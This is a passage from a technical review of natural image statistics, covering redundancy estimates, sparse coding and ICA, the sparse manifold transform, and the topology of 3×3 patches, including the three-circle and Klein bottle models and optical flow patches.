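White noise and natural scenes differ by 4.1 bits per pixel in the table. The power spectrum accounts for 1.9 of these, and the other 2.2 come from structure that covariances do not capture. Graham and Field estimate that pairwise correlations account for about 40 per cent of the total redundancy.

Petrov and Zhaoping (2003), in *Local correlations, information redundancy, and the sufficient pixel depth in natural images*, had reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They split the joint probabilities of neighbouring pixels into parts due to pairs and to triples. Pairs gave a redundancy of 50 per cent, and triples added only 4 per cent.

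In principle, triples of pixels can matter a great deal. Schneidman and Still's *Network information and connected correlations* gives an example with three two-valued variables, which could be black or white pixels. The first two are chosen at random, and the third is white exactly when the first two differ. Any two of the pixels are then independent, but the three together have one bit of redundancy, because any two determine the third. A study of pairs would find no redundancy.

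Differences in neighbourhood size explain much of the disagreement. At 6 bits per pixel, three pixels have 262,144 combinations of values and five have about a billion, so researchers can tabulate joint probabilities for only a few pixels. Eichhorn and colleagues point out that Petrov and Zhaoping used a neighbourhood of only five pixels and assumed that higher-order dependencies beyond a distance of three pixels are negligible. Many higher-order dependencies appear only in much larger groups. For example, an edge running the length of an 8×8 patch involves all 64 pixels. Chandler and Field's distances between whole patches capture such dependencies, but their estimate relies on the extrapolation.

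"Pairwise" probably also covers more in one study than in the other. Two neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually almost equal but occasionally, across an edge, very different. A table of joint probabilities records that pattern as a dependence between two pixels. Gaussian noise with the same covariance lacks the pattern, so in Chandler and Field's comparison the pattern is part of the remainder.

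Eichhorn and colleagues have doubts about both estimates. Relabelling the brightness scale, for example by taking logarithms as Ruderman did, changes the amount of redundancy assigned to second-order correlations, even though the relabelled images contain the same information. The division between pairwise and higher-order redundancy is therefore partly conventional. They add that nearest-neighbour estimates are difficult to make reliable in high dimensions.

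The total also depends on patch size. If the first pixel in a row takes 7 bits and each later one takes 3 given the pixel before it, a strip of 8 pixels averages 3.5 bits per pixel and a strip of 64 averages about 3.06, because the first pixel counts for less in a longer strip. Measuring how many bits one pixel adds, given its neighbours, yields 3 directly. *Lower bounds on the redundancy of natural images* (Hosseini, Sinz and Bethge, 2010) takes this approach, with a neighbourhood that grows around a single pixel, because averages over patches approach the limiting value more slowly. Even if 2.9 bits per pixel is exactly right for 8×8 patches, larger photographs should need fewer.

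### Rarity and dimension

The rarity of natural images does not imply that they have few dimensions. The dark 8×8 patches were one counterexample, and 64×64 images give a more extreme one. Keeping every pixel in the lower half of its range halves each side of a 4,096-dimensional cube. The smaller cube has only $2^{-4096}$ of the original volume, about one part in 10¹²³³, but it still has 4,096 dimensions.

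The measured entropy of scenes does not determine the dimension either. An 8×8 patch has 186 bits of entropy if each pixel independently takes one of seven or eight neighbouring grey levels, in which case the patches fill a 64-dimensional cube. It has nearly the same entropy, 184 bits, if 23 of the pixels use all 256 levels and the other 41 never change, in which case the patches lie in a flat 23-dimensional set.

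The entropy of these two collections grows at different rates as the camera becomes more precise. Doubling the number of grey levels, which halves the bin width, adds 64 bits per patch to the first and 23 to the second. This increase is one definition of a collection's dimension, and finding it requires entropies at several levels of precision.

When Petrov and Zhaoping varied the precision of the pixel values, the information shared by pairs and triples of pixels grew with the number of grey levels, then levelled off at around 64 levels, or 6 bits per pixel. If the values of two neighbouring pixels always lay on a curve, so that one determined the other, every extra bit would be shared and the growth would never stop. Beyond 64 levels, each extra bit is nearly independent from pixel to pixel, so small groups of pixels fill all the dimensions open to them. This does not contradict the manifold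 hypothesis, because a curved surface with 20 dimensions can easily include every combination of values of any three pixels. Measurements of three pixels are therefore weak evidence about groups of 64 pixels.

### Noise, rounding and the number of samples

Chandler and Field raise an objection to asking for the intrinsic dimension at all. A camera's sensor adds a small random error to every pixel, and rounding to whole grey levels adds another error of up to half a level. Photographs therefore spread a little in every direction, as the noisy scroll did, so the strict intrinsic dimension of 8×8 patches is 64 regardless of what they show.

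The thickness of the noise layer depends on the light. *3L-D* includes photographs at six levels of illumination, from daylight to near darkness. It reports a signal-to-noise ratio of 19 decibels at the first level below daylight, so the signal has about 80 times the power of the noise. Two levels further down, the ratio is 5 decibels, or about three to one.

Chandler and Field defined dimension relative to the number of samples, $N$. In a region with $D$ dimensions, the distance to the nearest neighbour shrinks as $N^{-1/D}$. (Many later estimators of intrinsic dimension start from the same scaling.) A plot of the average logarithm of that distance against the logarithm of $N$ therefore has a slope of $-1/D$, and the value of $D$ at a given $N$ is the relative dimensionality. Doubling the number of samples brings the nearest neighbour about 1 per cent closer in 64 dimensions and about 4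 per cent closer in 17. With few samples, neighbours are far apart and the slope depends on the broad shape of the data. With enough samples, the distances would shrink to the size of the noise, and every class of patch would have a relative dimensionality of 64.

At $2^{18}$ samples, or 262,144 patches, the relative dimensionality was about 45 for white noise, 27 for spectrum-matched noise and 17 for natural scenes.

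White noise has exactly 64 dimensions, since every pixel varies independently, so the method's estimate is 19 too low in the one case where the answer is certain. The rule $N^{-1/D}$ holds only if patches are dense enough to be spread evenly between a target and its nearest neighbour, and in 64 dimensions they are far too sparse. With Gaussian pixels, the nearest of 262,144 patches is still about two-thirds as far from the target as an average patch. Getting even one sample for each combination of brighter-than-average and darker-than-average pixels would take $2^{64}$ patches, and the $2^{18}$ patches in the sample are only enough to cover the combinations of 18 pixels. The figure of 17 for scenes is presumably too low as well, by an unknown amount. It therefore makes more sense to compare classes at the same sample size than to read any one figure as a count of coordinates.

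Noise can also have a low relative dimensionality. Chandler and Field measured smooth noise whose amplitude, rather than power, falls as $1/f^2$, and found a value of about 13, lower than that of photographs. This noise looks like soft blobs and has no edges or objects. It varies in all 64 directions, but so weakly in most of them that an estimate from 262,144 samples mainly reflects the few directions in which it varies most.

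Unequal axes cannot explain the difference between 17 and 27, because spectrum-matched noise has the same covariance eigenvalues as the scenes. The scene patches must therefore be concentrated in part of the ellipsoid. A curved surface would produce this concentration, as would a star of thin spikes, with each patch built from a few features. A mixture of many nearly uniform patches and fewer busy ones could also produce it.

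## Sparse coding

Evidence that patches of natural scenes are built from a few features at a time came first from hand-designed filters and later from features that programs learned from photographs.

### Filters that rarely respond

A filter is a small grid of positive and negative weights. Multiplying each pixel in a patch by the corresponding weight and adding up the products gives one number, the filter's response. In a Gabor filter, the weights form alternating positive and negative stripes that fade out on all sides. The filter responds strongly to a bar or edge with the right position, width and tilt, and hardly at all to a smooth surface.

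Gabor filters' responses to photographs are close to zero most of the time and occasionally very large. Simoncelli and Olshausen compare the distribution of responses to one photograph with a Gaussian of the same variance, and the photograph's distribution has a sharper peak at zero and much longer tails. Filter responses to noise with the same power spectrum lack these tails, so the tails come from structure that the power spectrum does not capture.

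The usual measure of such tails is kurtosis, the average fourth power of the response divided by the square of its average second power. A Gaussian has a kurtosis of 3, or 0 in papers that subtract 3. Suppose a filter's response is +1 or −1, equally often, for a fraction $p$ of patches and 0 for the rest. Both averages equal $p$, so the kurtosis is $1/p$, which is 100 for a filter that responds to one patch in a hundred.

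In the 1987 study that measured the spectra of six landscapes, Field also looked for the filters that concentrate most of an image's variance in the fewest large responses. He always used about as many filters as pixels, so filters with a narrower range of frequencies had to cover a larger area. The best filters for a picture of scattered dots were small and broadly tuned, almost like single pixels, and those for a sum of ten gratings were large and narrowly tuned. For the landscapes, the best filters were in between, covering 0.5 to 1.5 octaves of frequency.

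Simple cells, which are neurons in the primary visual cortex, have a similar range of bandwidths. Each responds to light and dark strips of a particular orientation in a small part of the visual field. Field admitted that six images were too few to prove anything, but *What Is the Goal of Sensory Coding?* (Field, 1994) reported the same agreement for 55 scenes. The kurtosis peaked when the filters' bandwidths matched those of cortical cells.

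### Compact codes and sparse codes

Field's 1994 paper distinguishes two ways of exploiting redundancy. A compact code describes every image with the same small set of units, for example by keeping only the leading principal components. In a sparse code, which Field calls "sparse distributed", all units are equally likely to be active across the whole collection, but only a few are active for any one image. No unit can be dropped, because each is used to represent some of the images.

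A collection of dot images can be sparse without lying near a single low-dimensional subspace. If one pixel in a hundred is lit, a 256×256 image has about 655 non-zero values out of 65,536, so a list of the lit pixels describes it compactly. But the lit pixels differ from image to image, so the collection spans all 65,536 dimensions, and a code that kept only 655 fixed positions would miss nearly all the dots in a typical image.

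Sparse coding does not change the number of dimensions. According to Field, it also preserves the total redundancy but moves it from relations between pixels, where it is hard to use, into the uneven response distributions of individual units. A later stage can exploit this redundancy by processing only the active units.

Covariances are not enough to determine which features to use. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Natural image statistics and efficient coding*, demonstrated this with a black-and-white picture of squiggly lines. They measured the joint probabilities of every pair of pixels up to 8 pixels apart, then generated a new image with the same pair statistics, and it had no lines. When they matched the joint probabilities of whole 3×3 blocks instead, the generated image contained lines. Identifying an oriented line takes at least three pixels, because any two pixels lie on some line.

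### Learning the features

Field had chosen the form of his filters in advance. Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, published in June 1996, let a program find the features itself. It describes a patch $I(x,y)$ as a weighted sum of features $\phi_i(x,y)$ with coefficients $a_i$, and tries to make the following cost small:

$$E = \sum_{x,y}\Big[I(x,y)-\sum_i a_i\,\phi_i(x,y)\Big]^2 + \lambda\sum_i S\!\left(\frac{a_i}{\sigma}\right).$$

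The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalizes activity, with $\lambda$ setting its weight and $\sigma$ a scaling constant. Olshausen and Field tried $|x|$, $\log(1+x^2)$ and $-e^{-x^2}$ for $S(x)$ and got similar results. All three penalize a few large coefficients less than many medium ones with the same total squared size. With $\log(1+x^2)$, for example, the penalty is 0.69 for a single coefficient of 1 and 0.81 for two coefficients of 0.71.

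The program alternates between two steps. In the inner step it holds the features fixed and adjusts the coefficients for one patch until they stop changing, following

$$\dot a_i = b_i - \sum_j C_{ij}a_j - \frac{\lambda}{\sigma}S'\!\left(\frac{a_i}{\sigma}\right).$$

Here $b_i$ is the match between feature $i$ and the patch, and $C_{ij}$ is the overlap between features $i$ and $j$. The first two terms together measure how well feature $i$ matches the part of the patch that the current coefficients leave unexplained, so overlapping features compete to explain the same edge. The last term pushes every coefficient towards zero.

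In the outer step, the program updates each feature by adding a small multiple of $\langle a_i(I-\hat I)\rangle$, the reconstruction error averaged over recent patches and weighted by the feature's coefficient in each patch. It also rescales each feature so that all coefficients keep the same variance. Otherwise, the program could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by doubling a feature and halving its coefficient.

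The training patches, 16×16 pixels each, came from ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest. Olshausen and Field first filtered the photographs to remove the highest frequencies and to flatten the power spectrum, since the squared error would otherwise depend mostly on low frequencies. The program started with 192 random features and updated them after every 100 patches. The features settled after about 4,000 updates, or 400,000 patches.

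Nearly all the learned features were short pieces of grating at different positions, orientations and scales, much like Gabor filters. To compare them with simple cells, Olshausen and Field mapped how each coefficient responded to single bright spots, as physiologists do with neurons. The resulting maps were very similar to the features.

| | Learned features | Simple cells |
|---|---|---|
| Average range of frequencies | 1.1 octaves | about 1.5 octaves |
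| Average ratio of length to width | 1.3 | about 2 |

On average, the learned features are stubbier and more narrowly tuned to frequency than typical cells, but they vary enough (a standard deviation of 0.5 on both measures) that their range includes typical cells.

The features the method learns depend on its input. When Olshausen and Field trained it on artificial images made of a few random pixels, it learned single pixels, and when they used images made of a few gratings, it learned gratings. The short oriented pieces must therefore reflect something in the photographs. The sparseness of the coefficients is weaker evidence, because the penalty makes them sparse even with random features. Their kurtosis was already 7 before training and rose to 20, while the entropy of a coefficient fell from 4.6 bits to 4.0. These gains came with an error of 10 per cent of the image variance.

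### Independent component analysis

Independent component analysis (ICA) has a different aim but produces similar features. It looks for linear filters whose responses are as statistically independent as possible. Simoncelli and Olshausen describe it as three operations on the cloud of data points. The first two, together called whitening, rotate the cloud to its principal components and rescale every axis to the same variance. The third is another rotation, which covariances cannot determine because whitening makes the variance the same in every direction. ICA chooses this rotation using higher-order statistics, typically by looking for the axes along which the data's distribution has the longest tails.

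Bell and Sejnowski (1997), in *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*, applied an algorithm of this kind to natural scenes and obtained localised, oriented filters. The filters' responses were more kurtotic than those of principal components or simple whitening filters.

The two methods are closely related. Minimising the cost $E$ amounts to finding the most probable coefficients when the coefficients are independent and have a heavy-tailed distribution, which is exponential for the penalty $|x|$ and Cauchy for $\log(1+x^2)$. Standard ICA has one filter per dimension and reconstructs each patch exactly, whereas sparse coding allows some error. *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (Olshausen and Field, 1997) developed the case in which features outnumber the effective dimensions of the input.

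Van Hateren and van der Schaaf compared ICA filters with simple cells in macaque monkeys in *Independent component filters of natural images compared with simple cells*. The distributions of frequency bandwidth, orientation tuning, aspect ratio and length matched well. The preferred frequencies did not, because the ICA filters clustered near the finest scale the pixel grid allows, while simple cells vary much more in scale. Ringach also found important differences between ICA components and macaque cells, according to *Ideal Binocular Disparity Detectors Learned Using Independent Subspace Analysis*.

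### Contrast can produce the same tails

A filter can respond weakly to most patches even though no patch activates only a few filters. Photographs have busy regions and nearly blank ones, and this variation in contrast is enough to give filter responses heavy tails. If each patch is Gaussian noise and one patch in ten has five times the contrast of the others, every filter's responses have a kurtosis of about 16, whatever the filter's shape. But all the filters respond together, strongly to high-contrast patches and weakly to the rest.

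In their study questioning earlier estimates of redundancy, Eichhorn and colleagues tested how much the shape of the filters matters. They took about 40,000 patches of 7×7 pixels from photographs made around Bristol, whitened them and applied a random rotation, which gives filters with no consistent orientation. To describe the tails, they fitted each filter's responses with a curve proportional to $e^{-|x/s|^p}$, where $p = 2$ gives a Gaussian and smaller values give heavier tails. For grey images, $p$ averaged 1.01 for the random filters and 0.84 for the ICA filters. Most of the departure from a Gaussian therefore appears even with random filters.

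They then fitted a model without features, which assumes that all directions in the whitened space are equally likely and models only the distribution of the vector's length, roughly the patch's contrast. This model has two parameters, while ICA on the same grey patches has more than a thousand. The table gives the average number of bits needed to code one pixel value under each model, up to a constant that depends on the precision of the pixels.

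| Model | Grey images | Colour images |
|---|---|---|
| Random rotation | 1.94 | 1.95 |
| Principal components | 1.90 | 1.87 |
| ICA | 1.85 | 1.78 |
| Contrast only | 1.65 | 1.67 |

For grey images, the contrast-only model improves on the random filters by more than three times as much as ICA does, and for colour images by almost twice as much.

Varying contrast cannot fully explain the heavy tails. If all directions in the whitened space were equivalent, all filters would have equally heavy tails, and ICA would return a different arbitrary set on each run. Instead, it returns oriented filters with measurably heavier tails than those of other filters. Photographs also keep visible lines and edges after whitening. Some directions are therefore special, but a single filter's heavy tails are weak evidence of this, because varying contrast would produce them anyway.

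### Features that stay dependent

The components that ICA finds in photographs are not independent. Simoncelli and Olshausen describe two filters applied to neighbouring places in an image. The filters' responses are uncorrelated, since knowing that one is positive does not help to guess the sign of the other. But when one response is large, whether positive or negative, the other varies more widely. No further linear transformation removes this dependence.

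Eichhorn and colleagues showed that the ICA coefficients of image patches are not independent. They permuted each coefficient separately across patches, which preserves its distribution but destroys any dependence on the others, and then converted the shuffled coefficients into responses of random filters. If the coefficients had been independent, the shuffle would not have changed the distribution of the responses. Instead, the heavy tails nearly vanished and the responses became close to Gaussian, as sums of many independent quantities do.

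Filter responses are dependent partly because photographs are not sums of objects. Near objects hide far ones, and an outline that crosses several filters' receptive fields excites them all together. Simoncelli and Schwartz added a non-linear step called divisive normalisation, which divides each squared response by a weighted sum of its neighbours' squared responses. This can largely remove the dependence, and it also reproduces cases in which a surrounding pattern suppresses a cortical neuron's response. However, the independent quantities are no longer the coefficients in a sum, so the objection to linear features still holds.

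### How much redundancy oriented features remove

Earlier studies had disagreed about the benefit of oriented filters. Lee and colleagues reported that ICA beat principal components by about 20 per cent on grey images and by more than 100 per cent on colour ones. Eichhorn and colleagues used the same colour photographs and measured a much smaller gain. For grey patches, any whitening followed by a random rotation removed 3.13 bits of redundancy per pixel value, and ICA removed a further 0.077 bits, or 2.39 per cent of its total. For colour patches, whitening and rotation removed 4.07 bits, and ICA removed a further 0.135, or 3.20 per cent of its total. Larger patches did not raise ICA's share appreciably.

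Chandler and Field estimated that the structure beyond the power spectrum amounts to 2.2 bits per pixel. Even if the true value were much smaller, ICA's gain from choosing oriented filters would account for less than half of it.

Eichhorn and colleagues also found that, at the same reconstruction error, principal components needed up to 1 bit less per coefficient than ICA. ICA's features are not perpendicular to each other, so rounding the coefficients divides the space into slanted cells, whose corners lie far from their centres. Principal components give rectangular cells, which keep the error small.

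One reply is that bits may be the wrong measure, since a small share of the statistics can account for most of what viewers recognise. Eichhorn and colleagues considered this, but found that patches drawn from the fitted ICA model looked no more like photographs than patches drawn from the random filters. Another reply draws on Field's view that a sparse code rearranges redundancy rather than removing it. The primary visual cortex has far more neurons than the optic nerve has fibres, so a sparse code there is unlikely to serve compression. This answers the objection for neurons, but it also means that the features' resemblance to simple cells does not measure how much of the structure of photographs they capture.

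The study's numbers apply to ICA with one filter per dimension. Codes with more features than dimensions could in principle do better, but two studies that Eichhorn and colleagues cite found that they had no clear advantage in the trade-off between bits and error.

### Five billion planes

Suppose that 8×8 patches did follow a sparse code exactly, with 128 features and six active in each patch. There are

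$$\binom{128}{6} = 5{,}423{,}611{,}200$$

ways to choose the six. Each choice gives a flat six-dimensional set, made up of all the patches that those six features can produce. A collection of such sets is a union of subspaces. Six numbers are enough to move around within any one of them, yet together they span all 64 dimensions of pixel space, provided the features do. A covariance matrix would show 64 non-zero eigenvalues, and dropping any direction would damage some of the patches.

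Counting only the six coefficients understates the information needed to describe the patch, because the description must also specify which features are active. Identifying one of the 5.4 billion possible sets takes about 32 bits, as much as four raw pixels.

Two flat sets that share five of their six features meet where the coefficient of the sixth feature is zero in each. Any of the other 123 features could be the sixth, so 123 six-dimensional sets meet along each five-dimensional junction. The union is therefore not a manifold, just as a figure eight is not a manifold because it crosses itself. Patches often lie near a junction, because heavy-tailed coefficients are most often close to zero and a patch with a small active coefficient is near a junction.

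The union would become a manifold if every active coefficient stayed above some minimum size and no two sets of six features could produce the same patch. The junctions would then be empty, leaving billions of separate flat pieces, each a six-dimensional manifold. If all patches used the same six features, the union would shrink to a single flat set, which is Field's compact code. Photographs meet neither condition, because edges fade gradually and different patches need different features.

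Sparse codes also describe photographs only approximately. With a smooth penalty such as $\log(1+x^2)$, most coefficients end up small but not exactly zero, because the penalty's slope goes to zero as the coefficient does. The penalty $|x|$ is equally steep at every nonzero value and does give exact zeros. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and a larger error, so the dimension of the flat sets depends partly on the researcher's choice of $\lambda$. The union of these sets is also less even than their count suggests, because some features, such as pieces of one contour, are active together much more often than others.

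### Features as landmarks on a manifold

Flat pieces are awkward for describing movement. When an edge slides slowly across a patch, one feature's coefficient falls while its neighbour's rises, and the sparse code jumps from one flat piece to another even though the image changes smoothly. The list of features also has no order, so it doesn't show when two features are the same edge in slightly different places.

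In *The Sparse Manifold Transform* (2018), Chen, Paiton and Olshausen tried to combine sparse coding with manifolds. They argue that a natural image is not a single point on a manifold of fixed dimension, because even a 16×16 patch can contain several edges moving in different directions, and the number of independent movements changes whenever something enters or leaves the patch. They propose instead that an image is a small set of points, each with its own strength, on a manifold of features whose four coordinates are horizontal position, vertical position, orientation and scale. The learned features are landmarks scattered over this manifold, and a point between landmarks activates several of them.

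In their illustration, eight active coefficients represent three components. If each component has four coordinates and a strength, the patch can vary in 15 ways. Eight coefficients can be enough because many flat eight-dimensional pieces can together approximate a curved 15-dimensional set, much as closely ruled lines approximate a sheet of paper. An image can therefore have fewer active features than ways it can change.

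The transform has two stages. It first computes a sparse code $\alpha_t$ for each frame of a video, then multiplies it by a matrix $P$ chosen so that each frame lies near the midpoint of its neighbours:

$$P\alpha_t \approx \tfrac12 P\alpha_{t-1} + \tfrac12 P\alpha_{t+1}.$$

Constraining the output's variance rules out the useless solution $P = 0$. Consecutive frames thus show which features are neighbours.

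Chen and colleagues first tried this on a disc with 300 landmarks and points that moved across it in straight lines. Two rows of the resulting matrix were enough to locate a single point, as in ordinary manifold learning. They used 21 rows to recover four points at once, with small shifts in their positions. Representing several points on one manifold thus takes more numbers than the manifold has dimensions.

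They then learned 4,000 features from 20×20-pixel patches of natural video and reduced each sparse code to 200 numbers. The sparse codes varied erratically from frame to frame, but the 200 numbers changed smoothly and still contained enough information to recover a good approximation of the video. The smoothness is modest evidence, since the method optimises for it. The arrangement of the features is more informative. For the 500 features with the clearest shapes, nearest neighbours under the transform were closer in length and orientation than nearest neighbours in pixel space, although the method had no information about either property. This supports the idea that the features form a continuous family, but they assumed the four coordinates rather than measuring them.

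*Minimalistic Unsupervised Representation Learning with the Sparse Manifold Transform* (Chen, Yun and colleagues, 2022) compares codes with one active feature per patch and codes with several. A single active feature treats each patch as a point near one landmark, as it would be on a single manifold. For handwritten digits, one active feature was enough for a nearest-neighbour classifier to label more than 99 per cent of images correctly. For small colour photographs, codes with several active features did better, as one would expect if photographic patches combine components.

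The same paper describes a kind of similarity that neither picture handles well. Two patches that each show an animal's leg may have no path of probable patches between them, yet both occur next to grass and a body. The 2022 version can therefore treat patches as neighbours because they occur in the same image, even if they are far apart in pixel space.

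## The geometry of small patches

Chen and colleagues assumed that edge features vary smoothly along a few coordinates, such as position and orientation. For very small patches, researchers can look for such a continuous family in the data, because a few million samples are enough to map the whole space of possible patches. Lee, Pedersen and Mumford did this for 3×3-pixel patches in *The Nonlinear Statistics of High-Contrast Patches in Natural Images* (2003).

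### From nine pixels to a sphere

Lee and colleagues drew 5,000 patches at random from each of 4,167 photographs in the van Hateren collection and took the logarithm of every pixel. They measured the contrast of a patch $x$ as

$$\|x\|_D = \sqrt{\sum_{i\sim j}(x_i-x_j)^2},$$

where the sum runs over the 12 pairs of pixels that share a side. From each photograph they kept the 1,000 patches with the highest contrast, about 4.2 million in all.

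They then subtracted each patch's mean and divided the result by its contrast, so that patches differing only in brightness or contrast became identical. Each patch has nine pixels, and fixing the mean and contrast removes two of the nine dimensions, so the patches lie on a seven-dimensional ellipsoid, which a change of coordinates turns into a sphere. For images with scale-invariant statistics, that change is the same as whitening, so Gaussian noise with the same power spectrum would spread evenly over the sphere. Any clustering on the sphere therefore comes from structure that the power spectrum doesn't capture. The distance between two patches is the angle between their points, measured from the sphere's centre.

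To measure the crowding without assuming any shape, Lee and colleagues divided the sphere into 17,520 cells of similar size and counted the patches in each. Half of the patches fall in cells that make up less than 6 per cent of the sphere's volume. Overall, the unevenness is 1.62 bits, meaning that a code that treated all parts of the sphere as equally likely would use 1.62 more bits per patch than necessary. Patches spread evenly over a third of the sphere would give the same figure, so the crowding is moderate on average, although it is strong for half of the patches.

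### The surface of step edges

The fullest cells are centred on blurred step edges, which are straight boundaries between a bright and a dark region. The edges are blurred because a camera pixel averages the light that falls on it, so a pixel that the boundary crosses has an intermediate value. After normalisation, these patches differ only in the angle of the boundary and its offset from the patch's centre. As these two numbers vary, the patch traces out a smooth two-dimensional surface within the seven-dimensional sphere.

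A horizontal edge through the centre, for example, gives a bright top row, a dark bottom row and a middle row halfway between. Moving the edge up by a quarter of a pixel darkens the middle row and moves the patch's point on the sphere by about 27 degrees. The surface winds through so much of the sphere that no point is more than about 60 degrees from it, and randomly placed points are most often about 43 degrees away.

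Half of the patches lie within 26 degrees of the surface formed by step edges, a region that takes up 9 per cent of the sphere's volume. The smallest set of cells that holds half of the patches takes up nearly 6 per cent, so step edges account for much of the crowding, but not all of it.

The density also rises towards the surface. Between 0.5 and 7 degrees, the number of patches per degree of distance $\theta$ grows as $\theta^{1.4}$. The volume per degree grows faster, as $\theta^4$, because there are five directions in which to move away from a two-dimensional surface in a seven-dimensional sphere. Lee and colleagues fitted the ratio as

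$$p(\theta) \propto \theta^{-2.5},$$

which increases without limit as $\theta$ approaches zero. They read this as evidence of infinite density on the surface itself.

Patches can be infinitely dense at the surface without lying exactly on it. Halving the width of the band divides its volume by 32 but the number of patches in it by only about 5, so the density rises even as the band empties. The number of patches within a distance $\theta$ of a point on the surface should grow roughly as $\theta^{4.4}$, where 2 of the exponent comes from movement along the surface and 2.4 from movement off it. The exponent would be 2 if the patches lay exactly on the surface and 7 if they were spread evenly over the sphere.

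The smoothness of the surface depends partly on the camera. Lee and colleagues repeated the analysis with about 790,000 patches from range images, which record distances to objects measured by a laser scanner. A pixel in a range image usually holds the distance to the nearest thing within it rather than an average, so intermediate values are rare. These patches cluster around isolated points instead of a continuous surface. About 80 per cent lie within 30 degrees of one of the 510 patches that contain only two values, in regions that make up 0.14 per cent of the volume. Turow and Perea (2026), in *An Extended Topological Model For High-Contrast Optical Flow*, point out that the difference fades as patches get larger, since later work found that range patches of 5×5 and 7×7 pixels lie along continuous circles, much like photographic ones.

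### Persistent homology

Lee and colleagues guessed a surface and then tested the guess, whereas persistent homology finds the overall shape of a set of points without choosing a surface in advance. It counts separate pieces, loops and enclosed hollows, which survive stretching and bending. A circle has one piece and one loop. The surface of a ball has one piece, one hollow and no loops, because any loop drawn on it can shrink to a point.

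A finite set of points consists only of separate pieces, so the method places a ball around each point and grows all the balls together. If the points are scattered around a circle, the balls start out separate, merge into a ring with one loop, and eventually fill the middle. Gaps in the sampling also create small loops, but these soon close as the balls grow. The method draws a bar for each feature, from the radius where it appears to the radius where it disappears. Researchers usually treat features with long bars as part of the underlying shape and those with short bars as accidents of sampling, but no fixed length separates the two.

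In *On the Local Behavior of Spaces of Natural Images* (2007), Carlsson, Ishkhanov and colleagues applied the method to the high-contrast patches that Lee and colleagues had collected. They studied only the densest parts of the sphere, because stray points can fill in a loop. They measured the distance from each patch to its $k$-th nearest neighbour and kept the $T$ per cent of patches with the shortest distances (Gunnar Carlsson, *Topology and Data*, 2009). A larger $k$ measures density over a wider region but loses local detail.

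### Circles and a Klein bottle

Carlsson and colleagues computed bars from 50 landmark patches in a sample of 50,000, with $k = 300$ and $T = 30$, and found one long bar for loops. The simplest shape with one loop is a circle, and the patches along it are ramps, in which brightness rises steadily in one direction. This direction makes one full turn around the circle. At 3×3 pixels, a ramp is hard to tell from a blurred edge through the centre, so this circle runs along the middle of the step-edge surface. *Divisive cover* (2017) repeated the analysis without landmarks.

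With $k = 15$, five long bars appeared. Many shapes have five loops, including five circles joined at one point, so the count does not identify the shape. Carlsson and colleagues proposed three circles. The first is the circle of ramps. The second contains only horizontal patterns. It goes from a ramp that is bright at the top, through a bar across the middle, to a ramp that is bright at the bottom, and back through a bar of the opposite contrast. The third does the same with vertical patterns. The second and third circles each cross the circle of ramps twice but do not meet each other.

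Adams, Atanasov and Carlsson (2011), in *Nudged Elastic Band in Topological Data Analysis*, recovered this shape in another way. They located the peaks of the density, drew paths between them, and adjusted each path until it followed the densest route. This gave a network of four points joined by eight arcs, which has 8 − 4 + 1 = 5 independent loops.

Horizontal and vertical patterns might dominate because of the pixel grid or because gravity makes them common in the world. Lecture notes from the LTCC, a mathematics teaching programme, report that when the study was repeated with the camera tilted by 45 degrees, the dominant patterns followed the true horizontal and vertical, not the pixel grid.

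All three circles fit on a Klein bottle, a closed surface that has no separate inside and outside. It cannot sit in three-dimensional space without passing through itself, but it has room in the seven-dimensional sphere. Before normalisation, each patch on it has the form

$$f(x,y) = \cos\psi\; R(s) + \sin\psi\; B(s), \qquad s = x\cos\varphi + y\sin\varphi,$$

where $R$ is a ramp and $B$ is a bar. The coordinate $\varphi$ is the direction in which the brightness changes. The coordinate $\psi$ is the profile along that direction: a ramp at 0 degrees, a bar at 90, the reversed ramp at 180 and a bar of the opposite contrast at 270. The pairs $(\psi, \varphi)$ and $(180° - \psi,\ \varphi + 180°)$ describe the same patch, because turning the direction around and mirroring the profile cancel out. A half-turn therefore joins the circle of profiles to its own mirror image. Joining it without the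 mirroring would give a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut.

The offset of a step edge corresponds closely to the profile coordinate $\psi$. Moving a horizontal edge a quarter of a pixel from the centre changes $\psi$ from 0 to about 27 degrees. Moving it half a pixel, to the boundary between two rows, brings $\psi$ to 45 degrees. The step-edge surface thus covers a strip on either side of the circle of ramps, and the Klein bottle extends this surface to include bars.

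The evidence for the Klein bottle is weaker than the evidence for the three circles. The team drew 10,000 patches from the densest 10 per cent of the full set, with $k = 100$, and again found three circles. Enlarging the sample did not produce the hollow that a Klein bottle should have. They reasoned that slanted bars would be the rarest patches on the bottle, so they picked 30 from the model, found the real patches closest to these, and added them to the sample. The persistence barcode then showed one connected piece, two loops and one hollow. These counts fit both a torus and a Klein bottle, but repeating the calculation modulo 3 instead of modulo 2 distinguishes the two, and the result matched the bottle. The added patches come from photographs, but the team used the model to choose them, so the test shows only that the data are consistent with a Klein bottle.

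The Klein bottle also leaves out many patches. *Move Schedules* (2021) reports that about 60 per cent of the high-contrast patches lie in a neighbourhood of the bottle that fills 21 per cent of the sphere's volume, so they are about three times as dense there as they would be if spread evenly over the sphere. *Topology Applied to Machine Learning* (2021) treats the circle, the three circles and the bottle as summaries of the same data at different resolutions.

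Similar shapes appear in larger patches. Carlsson's survey mentions three circles at 5×5 pixels, and *An Analysis on Natural Image Small Patches* reports a circle and a Klein bottle in selected subsets of 8×8 and 9×9 patches. According to *Reparameterization through Coverings and Topological Weight Priors* (2026), earlier researchers found a matching structure in the filters of trained convolutional networks, which scan images for small repeated patterns.

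### Optical flow patches

The shape can depend on which patches are selected, as studies of optical flow illustrate. Optical flow is the apparent movement of each pixel from one video frame to the next. Each pixel's movement has a horizontal and a vertical component, so a 3×3 patch has 18 numbers. In 2020 Adams and others proposed that common high-contrast flow patches lie near a torus, with one coordinate for the orientation of an object's boundary and the other for the direction of camera movement. Their patches came from *Sintel*, a computer-animated film for which the exact motion is known. However, persistent homology applied directly to the patches did not show a torus.

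Turow and Perea traced the problem to patches whose arrows show movement in several directions, with none predominating. They proposed that the dense patches form a three-dimensional manifold whose boundary is the torus. The additional patches fill in the torus, which removes the hollow that the method would otherwise detect.

The three-dimensional torus model covered the top 20 per cent of patches by contrast. Turow and Perea found that nearly all patches in the top 1 per cent instead lie near separate one-dimensional circles of sharp step edges. These patches occur mostly where a moving object meets its background.

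### Filter responses that line up

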